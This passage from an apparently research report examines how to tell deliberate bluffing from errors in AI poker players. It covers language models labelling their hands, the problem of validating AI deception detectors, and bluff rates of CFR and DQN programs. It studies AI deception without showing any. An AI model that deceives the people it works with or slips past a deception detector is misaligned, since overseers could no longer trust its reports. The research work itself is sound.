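| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | Bluff |
| A flush | Nothing | Misread hand |
| A flush | A flush | Value bet |
| Nothing | A flush | Attempted bluff with a strong hand |

The answers would not settle every case. A model that identifies its hand as worthless might still bet because it miscalculated the odds or picked the wrong amount. Someone would also have to ask what the bet was meant to make the opponent do.

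Random misreadings are another difficulty. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of hand one time in ten. If it makes a bet because of one of those misreadings, three separate copies will all read the cards correctly 73% of the time, in which case the researchers will mistake the error for a bluff. They could question the model straight after the bet, with its earlier reasoning still in the conversation, but it might then defend what it had written. Merrill and Srivastava's method of continuing from a fixed point in the reasoning could help, because each continuation would start from the same misreading.

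Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a lie detector for AI requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers do not yet have enough of them. They consider several workarounds, which they think are useful but not sufficient alone. Card games make part of the labelling easy because the computer records every card and bet, but researchers still need other evidence of what the player believed and intended.

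### Programs that bluff without giving a reason

Some poker programs produce no words at all. The two that Začiragić and colleagues studied learned by playing 100,000 hands of simplified poker against each other:

- **CFR** (counterfactual regret minimisation) works out how much each alternative action would have earned at every decision, and shifts towards the actions that would have earned more.
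- **DQN** (deep Q-network) uses past hands to estimate what each action will earn, and normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

Nobody taught either program to bluff. The researchers then recorded another 100,000 hands and counted bluffs in two ways. They first used a simple rule, counting any raise with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff. They also used a stricter rule that approximates the two-part definition at the start of this report, comparing each hand with the hands usually held when making the same raise.

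CFR tried more bluffs than DQN under both the simple rule and the stricter one. Under the simple rule, the opponent folded at once to 36% of CFR's bluffs and 34% of DQN's. Under the stricter rule, it folded at once to 37% of CFR's and 39% of DQN's.

The simple rule probably counts some value bets as bluffs. Each player has one private card, and a single shared card appears after the first round of betting. Before it appears, a nine beats the 28 cards from two to eight and loses to only 20 higher ones, so a player who raises with a nine has a better-than-average hand. Under the simple rule, CFR seemed to bluff most often with sevens, eights and nines, but under the stricter rule its bluffs were most common with fives, sixes and sevens.

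The fold rates do not show whether the bluffs were sound. If a weak hand can win only when the opponent folds, a four-chip bet has to work 33% of the time to break even when the pot is eight chips, and 50% when it is four. The researchers say that they did not train the programs for long enough to guarantee equilibrium play, so some of the bluffs may have been errors left over from incomplete training.

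An earlier study, *Learning to Bluff* (Hurwitz and Marwala, 2007), makes a bolder claim from less evidence. Hurwitz and Marwala trained programs to play Lerpa, in which players look at three cards and decide whether to compete for tricks or fold. Anyone who competes and wins no tricks pays into the next pot. In the paper's example, a program called Randy stayed in with a poor hand and lost every trick to a third player, while another called Roderick folded a very good hand. When the programs played the same cards repeatedly, Randy eventually learned to fold and Roderick started to play.

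Hurwitz and Marwala call this a successful bluff because it made Roderick drop out. But Randy lost and stopped playing the hand after learning the result, as a program correcting a mistake would also do. A single hand is not enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

People have long disagreed about whether bluffing is purely psychological or a matter of playing the odds, and Hurwitz and Marwala use the example to support the second view. Game theory partly supports them, since an equilibrium player can choose bluffs by rolling a die, without reading anyone's mind. But that player still knows that the hand is weak and that the bet needs the opponent to fold, so bluffing depends more on intent than on psychological insight.

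CFR and DQN have no stated intent, and whether they have any depends on how broadly one defines a goal. It is more practical to ask whether their weak bets depend on opponents folding. Researchers could test this as one might test a human bluffer, by having an opponent call every bet while the program keeps learning. If the program stops raising with its worst cards, it is reasonable to call those raises bluffs, but if it keeps raising with them after plenty of training, they are errors.

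These programs cannot misread a card, because they receive its rank and suit as exact data. But their estimates of what a raise will earn can be wrong. During training, DQN also chose at random at least 5% of the time to try out different actions. In a record of the cards and bets, a random raise with a three looks the same as a bluff.
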